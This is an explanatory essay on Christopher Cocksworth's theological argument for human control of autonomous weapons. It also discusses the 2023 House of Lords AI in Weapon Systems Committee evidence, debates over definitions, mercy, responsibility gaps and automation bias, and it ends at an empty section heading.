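# Christopher Cocksworth on human control of autonomous weapons

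## Who Christopher Cocksworth is and where he has spoken about AI weapons

Christopher Cocksworth (born 1959) is an English theologian and Church of England bishop. He was Bishop of Coventry from 2008 to November 2023 and sat in the House of Lords for about ten of those years. Since then he has been Dean of Windsor, the head of St George's Chapel at Windsor Castle. In 2023 he was a member of a Lords committee that examined artificial intelligence in weapon systems, and he later wrote an essay on the subject in The Living Church, an Anglican magazine. *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God* argues that decisions to kill must stay under human control because only people can judge and be answerable. The essay and his questions to witnesses in committee are his known record on the subject.

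Twenty-six Church of England bishops have seats in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the British Parliament. They have them because the Church of England is England's established church, and its bishops have belonged to Parliament since the Middle Ages. Only a bishop in charge of a diocese can hold one of these seats, so Cocksworth lost his when he left the diocese of Coventry for Windsor.

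### The committee

A select committee is a small group of members whom the House appoints to look into a subject. It collects written submissions, questions witnesses in public and publishes a report with recommendations. The Government has to reply, normally within two months, but does not have to follow the recommendations. Some Lords committees are permanent, but the AI in Weapon Systems Committee was a special inquiry committee, which the House set up for one inquiry with a year to report.

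The House of Lords appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* gives its remit as "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the idea came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, and that the committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions. Members also visited Cambridge and Scotland. They published their report, *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, on 1 December 2023. The UK Government replied in February 2024 with its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), and the Lords debated the report on 19 April.

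Cocksworth says the committee had 14 members from across the parties. Lord Lisvane, who belongs to no party, chaired it. Other members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former Conservative defence minister, and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former professional head of the armed forces. Cocksworth was the only bishop. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had submitted evidence, complained that the whole panel came from the political and military establishment and that some members struggled with the technology. Lord Houghton, by contrast, said in the April debate, which Hansard (2024) reports, that some of the expert witnesses had turned a practical problem of managing the battlefield into an ethical puzzle.

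The committee's report wanted the armed forces to continue adopting AI, but with conditions. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* lists the main conditions. The Government should take a lead in international talks on regulation, adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep human control at every stage of such a weapon's life, and reform the way it buys software-heavy equipment.

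UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry* dates Cocksworth's membership of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee from 31 January to 6 November 2023, so he left 25 days before the committee published its report. By then he had heard much of the evidence, including that given on 7 September by James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, and senior defence staff (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). In the essay he singles out two of the report's points with approval, that ethics should be at the centre of government policy and that human control should run through a weapon's whole life. The rest of the report is best read as the committee's collective view, which he may not share in every detail.

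### What the committee was looking at

Phalanx, a fast-firing, radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against an incoming missile, came up repeatedly in the hearings. Lord Hamilton told the Lords that most major Royal Navy ships carry it. The crew can control the firing themselves or switch the gun to automatic. On automatic, the radar picks up an approaching object, the computer compares it with a stored description of a threat, and if the two match, the gun fires without anyone pressing a button.

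In automatic mode, Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as most witnesses used the term, meaning a weapon that, once activated, uses sensors to select targets and apply force to them without further human action. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave a very similar definition in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* for 30 March 2023, and named Phalanx as an example. The officer who switches Phalanx to automatic chooses a category of target, roughly anything that flies at the ship like a missile, and the system then selects which object to hit and when. With an ordinary guided missile, a person designates the particular target.

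This definition does not involve AI. Automatic ship defences are decades old and need no machine learning. The current worry is mostly about weapons that use AI to recognise targets, because the stored description of a target can then become so complicated that the person using the weapon no longer knows what will set it off.

On 25 May, Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, explained to the committee the difference between a *human in the loop* and a *human on the loop*. A human in the loop can start or stop each action, as when an operator has to authorise Phalanx to fire. A human on the loop oversees the system as a whole but not each event, like an officer who watches Phalanx work on automatic, ready to switch it off. In Boulanin's view, a weapon can have such a supervisor and still be autonomous.

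*Meaningful human control* is the more demanding and vaguer idea. It requires that people understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force well enough for the decision to count as theirs. Boulanin credits the term to Article 36, a British campaign group, and says it includes "meaningful" because a bored or over-trusting supervisor may control nothing. The Ministry of Defence prefers the term "context-appropriate human involvement". Witnesses disagreed on whether Phalanx passes the test. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* for 20 April 2023 that he could not see meaningful human control in a split-second defence of a ship. Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, thinks missile defences of this type are already under effective control. Payne seems to have had the moment of firing in mind, and Moyes the limits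 people set beforehand, and much of the argument over human control depends on which of these people mean.

The two central duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on conduct in war, are distinction and proportionality. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Both are fairly easy to meet with Phalanx, which fires at objects in the air, usually over open sea, where, as Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office pointed out, there should not really be any civilians. But a small change of task can make the same technology much harder to defend. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave the example of Mantis, a German system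 that shoots down mortar shells in flight. He said that, according to the manufacturer's small print, it can also work out where a shell came from. If it then fired back at that spot by itself, it might be firing into the middle of a village without anyone having checked who was there.

### Why the missing definition matters

There is no internationally agreed definition of AWS. Boulanin counts Phalanx as an autonomous weapon, but Sharkey does not. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* for 8 June 2023, Sharkey put it in a separate class of weapons that sense and react to military objects, and kept "autonomous weapon" for machines to which people have handed the decision to kill. Moyes, who also co-ordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign, said at the same hearing that missile defences work in the way that defines an AWS, but that he would not ban them. So when someone calls for a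 ban on autonomous weapons, it is unclear whether the ban would include the Phalanx gun on a Royal Navy ship.

Lord Grocott, a Labour member, put it to the witnesses that states that want an agreement about these weapons need to know what they are agreeing about. Lord Browne later reminded the House of two further warnings from the evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had said that loose terms were already creating damaging ambiguity between governments, and Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford ethicist, feared that unscrupulous states could build autonomous weapons and never call them that. Christian Enemark, another academic witness, told the committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that Britain looked like something of an international outlier on the question.

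The Ministry of Defence held that a narrow definition would soon be out of date and might get in the way of international talks. Ovink said that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, as far as he knew, never defines a nuclear weapon, and warned that a rigid national definition might make it harder for a country to join a later agreement. The treaty comparison seems weak, because diplomats in the 1960s did not disagree about which objects were nuclear weapons, while the committee's own witnesses disagreed about a gun that has been at sea for decades. Ovink's point about rigidity is better, and the committee partly addressed it. In *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, the committee asked for flexible working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous systems, but the Government declined to adopt any.

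On 30 March Cocksworth recalled the ministry's reassurances that it wanted nothing to do with weapons that "really are autonomous". Without a definition, nobody could check what that promise covered. His essay does not define "so-called Autonomous Weapon Systems" either, and it does not mention Phalanx. He insists on the principle of human control but grants that what it means for each weapon is complex in practice.

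### What he has said, and in what capacity

The essay is by far the most important source, because in it Cocksworth argues a case in his own name. Its exact date is uncertain. He discusses the published report, so he must have finished the essay after 1 December 2023, and he describes Nicole Kunkel's book on the ethics of lethal functions in weapons as due out the following year. He wrote it for fellow Christians, in a magazine on whose board he sits, and he starts from the book of Genesis.

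Cocksworth chaired the committee's hearing on 25 May 2023 because Lord Lisvane could not be there. The *Corrected oral evidence* for that day records that he opened with the worry that people come to rely too much on what a machine recommends, and gave his own satnav as an example. Later he asked whether existing law was sufficient, a question Lord Grocott had raised a few minutes earlier and Cocksworth, as chair, had held over.

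He also spoke at three other hearings:

- On 30 March he asked how a commander could judge the right degree of human involvement in a weapon that keeps adapting, and whether lawmakers ought to prepare now for weapons that officials called a long way off.
- On 20 April he asked whether private companies act as a moral check on the Ministry of Defence, as the ministry had suggested, by refusing work they disapprove of. He also raised the idea of a "digital Hippocratic oath" for technologists. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe replied that employees at some large technology firms had indeed pushed back against Pentagon contracts, but that shareholders and the bottom line still pulled the other way.
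- On 8 June he asked Moyes whether IHL needed a significant new development or only a layer of interpretation.

The transcripts list him at further sessions, including the hearing with the war historian Lawrence Freedman on 11 May. Questions like these are weak evidence of what a person believes, because committee members divide up the topics and often put views to witnesses that they do not hold themselves. The remark about the "long way off" comes closest to an opinion, since he went on to suggest that it "might be nearer than we might anticipate". But it was still a question, and it shows what concerned him more than what he wanted the Government to do.

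When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Cocksworth attended but could not speak because he no longer had a seat. The Bishop of Newcastle mentioned him in her speech, which appears in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement*. She said that he would be delighted at the attention the report was getting, and hoped he did not mind her speaking on his behalf "in this regard". She then discussed just war and the danger of shifting moral burdens on to machines. Much of this is close to what he has written, but she did not present it as his.

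## His argument from human dignity, judgment and responsibility

Cocksworth joined the committee with a view about what he calls the "distinctive dignity of humanity", and he says that the inquiry strengthened it. He found much of the military's use of AI uncontroversial. In The Living Church he objects to weapons that take over the decision to kill, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God made human beings in his own image, and so gave them the ability to reason and to come to wise judgments about particular cases.
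2. Machines only compute. People who call this intelligence start to believe that a weapon is competent to decide who lives and who dies.
3. Decisions to kill need judgment, because someone has to see the whole situation, be free to depart from the plan, and be capable of mercy.
4. To act responsibly is to make judgments that stand up to moral scrutiny, and to expect to answer for them, to other people and finally to God.
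5. People who pass this calling on to a machine deny their own humanity and will end up deforming it.
6. Weapons must therefore stay under proper human control.

Cocksworth makes two arguments without separating them, one about competence and one about duty. The first is that machines would make bad decisions about killing. The second is that people must make these decisions and answer for them, however well a machine might do. If machines improve, the first argument weakens but the second stays about as strong as before.

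Only the first step of the argument and its language of calling strictly depend on belief in God. A secular reader can start instead from people's ability to weigh reasons and hold each other to account, which is close to Kant's ground for human dignity, and still follow most of the argument. Without the religious premise, however, the argument no longer guarantees that machines could never do the same.

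### Computing and judging

Cocksworth thinks people who project human features on to machines are "only one step away from idolatry". Secular readers don't think in terms of idolatry, but they can share the practical worry that describing a weapon in human terms will lead people to trust it.

His main source is Nicole Kunkel, a Protestant theologian in Berlin, who has the same complaint about the word "autonomous". Kunkel (2021) points out in *Autoregulative Waffensysteme* that for Kant autonomy meant giving oneself moral laws. A thermostat adjusts the temperature without help, but somebody else chose the temperature. She thinks autonomous weapons likewise pursue goals their designers gave them, so she calls them "autoregulative". She fears that continuing to call them autonomous will lead people to hand over decisions that machines cannot sensibly make, or to begin thinking of themselves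 as machines.

Cocksworth knew of Kunkel's book, *An Ethical Evaluation of Lethal Functions in Autoregulative Weapons Systems*, before it came out on 30 December 2024. Kunkel (2024) argues that these weapons would very probably increase the risk to people who take no part in the fighting, and that nobody can operate them responsibly unless a human is in control. Her position is contingent pacifism, which allows force only as a last resort.

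Defenders of these weapons can reply that the word "autonomy" makes no difference to their argument. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has made the best-known moral case for them, explains in a footnote to *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that by autonomy he does not mean free will or moral agency. But later in the article he imagines weapons "properly inculcated with a moral ability" to obey the laws of war. This is more or less the shift in meaning that Kunkel warns about, though it shows only that the word makes the shift tempting, not that it has led anyone to field a bad weapon.

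Cocksworth also draws, through Kunkel, on Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between *reckoning* and *judgment*. Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who died in 2025, summarised it in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. A system reckons when it manipulates representations it receives as input, and Smith thought that both old rule-based AI and modern machine learning do nothing else. Judgment requires a commitment to the world those representations are about. If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup jump two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, and he would look for the mistake. A system with judgment also has to care whether it is right, so something must be at stake for it.

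Smith's other example is more relevant to weapons. A child who has let a catastrophe happen might protest, "But I did everything you said!" People leave children with adults because no list of instructions covers everything that matters. A weapon that carried out a massacre by following its programming would, like the child, have followed its instructions.

However, the distinction does not fully support Cocksworth's argument. He writes that God enables people to judge, which suggests that the gap between people and machines is permanent. Smith thought that human cultures had developed judgment over thousands of years and that no existing or proposed AI came near it. But he also expected people to live alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures", a phrase the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in her tribute to him (*On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, 2026). His claim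 about the AI he knew may not hold for future systems.

### The men with the coffin

On 8 June 2023, with Cocksworth present, Noel Sharkey told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee about US marines in Afghanistan who had caught a group of insurgents in an alleyway. The marines were about to shoot when they noticed the men were carrying a coffin. They lowered their guns, took off their helmets, bowed their heads and let the men pass. Sharkey said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all.

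Cocksworth does not use the story in his essay, but it illustrates his claim that killing needs judgment better than anything he does use. The marines saw that they were looking at a funeral, and they were free to change their minds. Assuming the men were fighters who had not surrendered, the law of war probably allowed the marines to shoot, so they held back out of respect or pity rather than because of a rule. The story does not support his claim about responsibility, since nobody died and nobody had to answer for anything. It is also a single anecdote, and Sharkey gave no source for it.

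Sharkey was making a narrower point about training. A machine-learning system can cope with new examples roughly like those it was trained on, but battlefields are full of things that nobody anticipated. A special rule would not help, because if you trained a weapon to spare people with coffins, "all insurgents would be carrying coffins". Insurgents could exploit the marines' respect for funerals too, though marines can become suspicious when coffins keep appearing. The part of the story about recognition is now the weakest, because a current AI model could very likely identify a funeral in a camera image. Whether a weapon using that model would then hold fire depends on what its makers had decided about funerals.

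The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus has the best secular version of the point about mercy. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he argues that human agency matters in war because a person can refuse an order. Once an autonomous weapon has selected someone who fits its target category, it attacks, and nobody is there to revise the decision. Enemy soldiers have no moral claim against being shot in combat, but it can still be better to spare them, since many have done nothing except be in the wrong place at the wrong time. Cocksworth refers to the freedom "to do otherwise", in quotation marks but without a source. The phrase may come from Leveringhaus, whose earlier book Kunkel quotes on the same point.

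Leveringhaus concedes that ordinary weapons had already left little room for mercy, since NATO's pilots over Kosovo dropped their bombs from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. He replies that a pilot still has to decide to press the button. He also accepts that if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, this could outweigh the loss of human agency. He concludes that defenders of the weapons need a strong case. Cocksworth says human control is essential, which is a stronger claim than Leveringhaus's argument can support.

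### Arkin and the record of atrocity

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin thinks that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It feels no anger and need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the habit of people under stress of fitting new information to what they already believe, which probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and report any crimes by the soldiers alongside it.

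Cocksworth cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Troops who were angry were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

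Cocksworth wants people to "retain confidence in human judgment", but he describes that judgment at its best and does not mention atrocities. Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave, which is fairer if the question is which would kill fewer civilians.

Belief in God does not settle this either. The theologian Wolfgang Engelhardt, who worked for decades in the defence industry, takes the protection of life as the highest good and supports the weapons. Tretter (2026) reviews Engelhardt's book alongside Kunkel's in *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten*. Engelhardt thinks a ban would be premature until science has refuted the claim that autonomous weapons do better, legally and morally, than the average combatant. Leveringhaus puts the burden of proof on the other side. Tretter finds Engelhardt's position very risky in a tense world and prefers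 Kunkel's caution.

Arkin himself makes some of the good replies to his argument. He was describing a hope, backed by a prototype that his laboratory had tested in simulation, and he listed distinguishing combatants from civilians as an unsolved problem. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, and he wanted to limit the weapons to narrow, well-defined situations.

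A machine that felt no fear or anger would also feel no pity. Arkin reports that in one set of Second World War interviews, only 15% of the men had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have disputed those figures, but if they are even roughly right, soldiers have spared many people whom a machine would have shot. Atrocities also have causes other than anger. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, punishment and military usefulness, and an obedient machine would suit commanders with those aims. Renic and Schwarz (2023) take up this point in *Crimes of Dispassion*, recalling that systematic killing was part of some of the darkest episodes in history. They argue that it degrades the killers as well as the victims.

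### What AI's performance in 2026 changes

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal Science that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

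Diagnosis is a standard example of expert judgment. Smith would probably have insisted that the system only calculated, and Mitchell, who mentions AI's gold medals in mathematics competitions, still thinks Smith's distinction holds. But if diagnosis can be mere calculation, knowing that machines only calculate no longer helps us predict how well they will do. Machines now have a good deal of judgment if the word means getting hard cases right. If it means caring about the world and having something at stake in it, they may have none, but it does not follow that they would kill the wrong people more often than soldiers do. Cocksworth needs the first meaning when he says that humane warfare depends on judgment, and the second when he denies that machines have it.

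The medical result does not apply directly to war. Those cases had right answers, and patients do not usually try to deceive the doctor, as an enemy might. A commander who weighs expected civilian deaths against a military advantage has no established right answer to check against, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the decision. Even so, it would be unwise to base the case for human control on machines being bad at hard decisions.

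Better machines could most easily undermine Cocksworth's claims that people see a situation as a whole and assess its consequences in a way that machines cannot. They would only partly answer his point about mercy. A weapon might hold fire more often than a soldier would, as Arkin hopes, but nobody at the scene would have taken pity on the person it spared. Even a machine that never made a mistake would not undermine the claim that people must answer for killing.

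### Answering for a death

Richard Moyes gave the committee the simplest secular version of this claim when he said that the laws of war put duties on people, and that people will have to account for what they do. Arkin, Cocksworth's main opponent, agrees, and writes that these weapons have no moral agency and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. So Cocksworth and Arkin differ less about who should be responsible than about whether deploying the weapon is enough to make someone responsible for each death.

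Leveringhaus thinks that someone is often responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does, because a person who releases a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably has chosen to impose that risk on others. States can also compensate victims. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage, although he had acted on his own. If Leveringhaus is right, people who use an autonomous weapon do not pass responsibility to the machine, and a responsibility gap remains only where nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

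Cocksworth could accept most of this, because he is worried about people who *evade* their responsibility, and people can do that while remaining fully responsible. Kunkel develops this idea from Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian whom the Nazis executed in 1945. Bonhoeffer held that acting responsibly can mean taking guilt on oneself, and he called forgiveness that requires nothing of the person forgiven "cheap grace". As Tretter explains Kunkel's view, a weapon that kills by itself comes close to allowing violence without guilt. The secular equivalent is that somebody ought to feel the weight of a killing, because people who do not feel it will kill too easily.

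There is some evidence for this in a speech that Helen-Ann Hartley, the Bishop of Newcastle, gave to the Lords on 19 April 2024. The Diocese of Newcastle's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems?* contains the full text, in which she quoted an intelligence officer as saying, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier". But she was discussing a database that identified targets, not a weapon that fired at them, so keeping a person in charge of the trigger may not be enough to prevent the evasion.

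Cocksworth's prediction that delegation will deform humanity is the weakest part of his argument, because he gives no evidence for it. Smith similarly feared that people would be so impressed by machines that they would come to expect less of human thought. But killing also damages people. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which 98% of troops who survived 60 days of continuous combat suffered some psychiatric trauma. A machine that spared soldiers this might protect their humanity. Cocksworth would presumably answer that anyone who takes a life should bear some of the burden, but readers who do not already agree have little reason to be persuaded.

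Secular writers who appeal to dignity more often mean the dignity of the person the weapon kills. Moyes told the committee that it is dehumanising to reduce people to data points and process them for death. Leveringhaus objects that an artilleryman who fires at enemy positions does not choose his victims as individuals either, so if autonomous killing violates their dignity, much of ordinary warfare does too. This objection weakens Cocksworth's argument less than Moyes's. Cocksworth believes that the target also bears God's image, but his argument is mostly about what happens to the person who gives up the decision.

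### Translating values into weapons

Hartley wanted the armed forces to name and explain their values and then translate them into the "command and control" of autonomous weapons. She thought this mattered most where justice differs from a utilitarian calculation of costs and benefits, the kind of ethics computers handle most easily. She wanted designers to build in virtue from the start. At best, she said, such weapons could strengthen the moral side of just war by reducing or eliminating collateral damage. She also believed that the armed forces could not refuse the new possibilities of AI. Lord Hamilton went further in the same debate. *AI-enabled weapons systems need human values, says Bishop of Newcastle* (Church Times, 2024) quotes his warning of "a serious disadvantage" if enemies adopted AI with enthusiasm and Britain did not.

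Cocksworth writes that acting ethically is more than working out whether decisions "meet certain programmed criteria". He thinks Hartley's translation of values into instructions always loses something. In Sharkey's coffin example, an engineer turns respect for the dead into an instruction not to shoot at coffins. The enemy can then exploit that instruction, and the weapon cannot tell when following it no longer makes sense.

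The two bishops are closer than this suggests. Hartley warned against shifting the moral burden on to a system with "no moral capacity", and she wanted human responsibility attached to each action. Cocksworth wants human control to begin with a weapon's design, and designers can hardly exercise that control without programming some limits into the weapon. Programmed restraint is better than none, but the bishops differ over how much to hope for from it, and Hartley is nearer to Arkin than Cocksworth is.

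### Three questions about peace

Near the end of the essay, Cocksworth raises but does not answer larger questions from the just war tradition, the body of Christian and later secular thought about when and how people may fight. He says these questions apply to all weapons and thinks Kunkel puts them well.

Cocksworth asks whether autonomous weapons will limit violence during a war (*jus in bello*). Arkin hopes they will, and Sharkey doubts it. Leveringhaus thinks it would usually be reckless to use an unpredictable weapon near civilians, but perhaps not in very remote places. Kunkel is willing to consider using autonomous weapons in the deep sea or in a clearly bounded airspace.

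Cocksworth also asks about the reasons for going to war (*jus ad bellum*), particularly whether the weapons will help establish peace, a concern he traces to Augustine in the fifth century. Critics often say that a country that risks no soldiers will fight more readily. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can show this, and adds that more wars would not necessarily mean more unjust ones. He is more worried about small, secret attacks that never count as wars and so escape public scrutiny.

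The remaining question is whether the weapons will help or hinder a just and lasting peace after the fighting (*jus post bellum*), which Kunkel thinks the debate has neglected. Former enemies must be reconciled and war criminals brought to justice, and she argues that both become harder if a machine has killed people by mistake and nobody can work out who was responsible. This could be true even if the weapons had reduced the total harm, so it supports human control without appealing to God or assuming that machines are worse than soldiers. Leveringhaus has a more practical worry, that autonomous weapons might outlast a war as landmines do. He asks how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas after the fighting had stopped.

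## Whether people can keep control of fast weapon systems

Cocksworth thinks human control of weapons is essential, but while chairing the hearing on 25 May 2023 he raised two doubts about whether people can exercise it. In that day's transcript, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), he admits to following his satnav while thinking "I'm not quite sure that is right, but I'll do it anyway". At other times he decides that it is always wrong and ignores it, which he thought no more helpful. A few minutes later he asked how anyone could keep meaningful control of weapons that act so fast.

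Researchers call the satnav problem *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Speed makes it worse, because someone with two seconds to approve a target has no time to check it.

### The person watching the machine

Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, told Cocksworth that it was irresponsible to make people decide alongside machines that decide in less than a second. In slower operations, he said, drone pilots get tired and let the machine handle the low-risk stretches, so they are unprepared when a high-risk moment suddenly arrives.

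Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on a Pentagon AI project, made a similar point to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 29 June. She said people are "extremely poor supervisors of machine activity", particularly when the machine is nearly always right, because watching it is boring. If she is right, making a weapon more reliable will also make its supervisor less alert. Although Nolan knew about automation bias, she had put a bug into her own code the week before because ChatGPT recommended the change.

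She also told a story she had heard from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two navy pilots were on a training exercise, and one selected the tube that held a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system detected that something was blocking the tube and switched to another, so the aircraft fired a live missile. The pilot was strictly in the loop, since nothing would have fired until the pilot pulled the trigger, but did not control which missile was fired.

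Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, another committee member, gave the Lords a more troubling example in April 2024 (Hansard). People using the Lavender targeting system in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds considering each target. They were in the loop too, but it is hard to see what they could have checked in that time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concludes that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions", and attributes this to automation bias and short decision times.

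This evidence consists of anecdotes, press reports and an advocacy group's assessment. It is good reason to think the problem is real, but it isn't enough to estimate how large the problem is. To measure its size, researchers would have to give comparable operators the same targets with and without the machine's advice, make some of the advice wrong, and count the extra mistakes.

Paul Lincoln, the Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 7 September that cold, wet, tired and hungry soldiers also make mistakes, and that better analysis should help them. This is a reasonable reply, but the analysis will help only if soldiers feel able to reject it. Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Oxford ethicist, had told the committee on 27 April that the armed forces should train people and protect their ability "to disagree and to do otherwise".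 Cocksworth was in the room, so the phrase "to do otherwise" in his essay may come from her and not from Leveringhaus.

### Deciding in advance

Jurriaan van Diggelen, who works on human-machine teams at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, gave Cocksworth the most constructive answer about speed. He said people can exercise *prior control* by thinking through what might happen before an operation and telling the machine what to do in each case. The machine then follows those instructions on its own. He said human teams do this all the time. Prior control lets people make the decision when they have time to think, but they have to foresee how events might unfold and know how the machine will behave.

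He proposed *calibrated trust* as a remedy for over-reliance. The machine would alert its operators when its output is uncertain or its input is unlike its training data, and they would gradually learn when to step in.

Lord Browne doubted that prior control would work with machines that may behave differently in circumstances that look identical. Van Diggelen replied that people could test a system for well-defined tasks and should not use it if its behaviour was very unpredictable. He also conceded that an enemy will deliberately act in ways the system was not trained on.

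Calibrated trust looks weaker to me than prior control, because it depends on the machine detecting when it is in conditions it can't handle reliably. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and neither operators nor current systems can consistently spot these failures in time. If so, operators would get no warning in some of the cases where they most need it.

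Muffy Calder wanted people to ask what the AI does in a system before they argue about controlling it. She said she was worried about AI that fires the weapon, but not AI that runs the air conditioning. Ramchurn suggested that, depending on the risk, designers can make a machine ask permission, act and then report, or act without telling anyone. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, also argues that people can control military AI in various ways, and that a workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of these ways. This seems right, since "human control" could mean that someone approves each shot or that someone wrote the rules a year earlier.

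### Houghton's case for delegation

Lord Houghton, the former head of the armed forces, made the best case against asking for too much control at the moment of firing. On 27 April he told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that AI can inform a decision, make it, or carry it out. When voice and face recognition help confirm a target, AI informs the people on a targeting board, who then decide. When someone launches a missile that finds a preloaded target, AI carries out a human decision. Most of the worry is about systems in which AI does all three without a person in between.

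Even then, Houghton said, whoever delegated authority to the system remains legally responsible. He described the battlefield as "a hugely regulated environment", with targeting directives and rules of engagement, and thought killer robots would never get past these controls. If a weapon left no room for proper human involvement, he wanted an outside board to approve it only if repeated tests had shown it worked 99.9% of the time. Otherwise, he argued, the people fighting would have too much to learn and judge.

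Nolan's evidence supports Houghton's argument. If people are bad at supervising machines, testing the machine thoroughly may protect civilians better than having a bored lieutenant watch a screen. Earl Attlee, who was not on the committee, raised a practical difficulty in the 2024 debate. Both sides in Ukraine jam the links between drones and their operators. A drone that needs an operator's permission to attack is useless once it loses its link, and Attlee thought that a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones select targets without an operator if they were capable of it.

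Testers would need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a weapon met the 99.9% standard. This assumes that each use has the same small chance of failure, independent of the others. If the true success rate were exactly 99.9%, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. A weapon that only just met the standard would still fail, on average, once in every thousand uses.

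The trials would also have to resemble the war. Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher who works with the Stop Killer Robots campaign, pointed out that her 80% accuracy and Lord Sarfraz's might differ if they had labelled the data differently. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, and the criticism applies equally to a flat 99.9%. Taddeo liked the idea of deciding before deployment, but said that nobody yet had the criteria. Lord Hamilton suspected that only war would show whether the systems worked, and Calder agreed that nobody really knows until they use a system in the real world.

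Hamilton made a more basic objection, that human control of an autonomous weapon is "a contradiction in terms". He preferred to make a commander responsible for the whole system and for withdrawing it if it went wrong. Calder replied that autonomy comes in degrees, so a system can be autonomous in some functions and under control in others. This resolves the contradiction, but Hamilton's proposal does not depend on there being one. He and Houghton both think a named person can be responsible for a weapon without controlling each of its actions.

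### Officers who answer for what they do not control

Taddeo thinks this arrangement can create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. She told the committee that to hold someone responsible for an outcome in war, we have to trace it back to what somebody intended. When an AI system does something unpredictable, it is hard to say that the designer, the developer or the user intended it, and a large, changing group of engineers may have built the system. She did not expect better knowledge of the systems to close the gap, because she regards the unpredictability as part of the technology.

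Houghton can reply that there is no gap, since the law already holds whoever delegated the authority responsible. But Taddeo wanted more than legal responsibility. She feared that officers would have to answer for weapons they could neither control nor understand. Under Houghton's rule, someone would always be responsible, but that person might have done nothing wrong.

Leveringhaus answers that people who release an unpredictable weapon have chosen to impose the risk. This applies well to a general who could have used something else, but much less well to a captain ordered to use a weapon that a board has certified as 99.9% reliable. If that weapon destroys a school, most of the blame seems to belong to the people who tested it, bought it and sent it there.

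Cocksworth worries about people evading responsibility, and an arrangement like this would let senior people do so by passing theirs down to the captain. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as "a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment". Testing could also become a pretext if commanders treated a certificate as a reason to stop thinking about where they were sending the weapon.

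### A ship and a street

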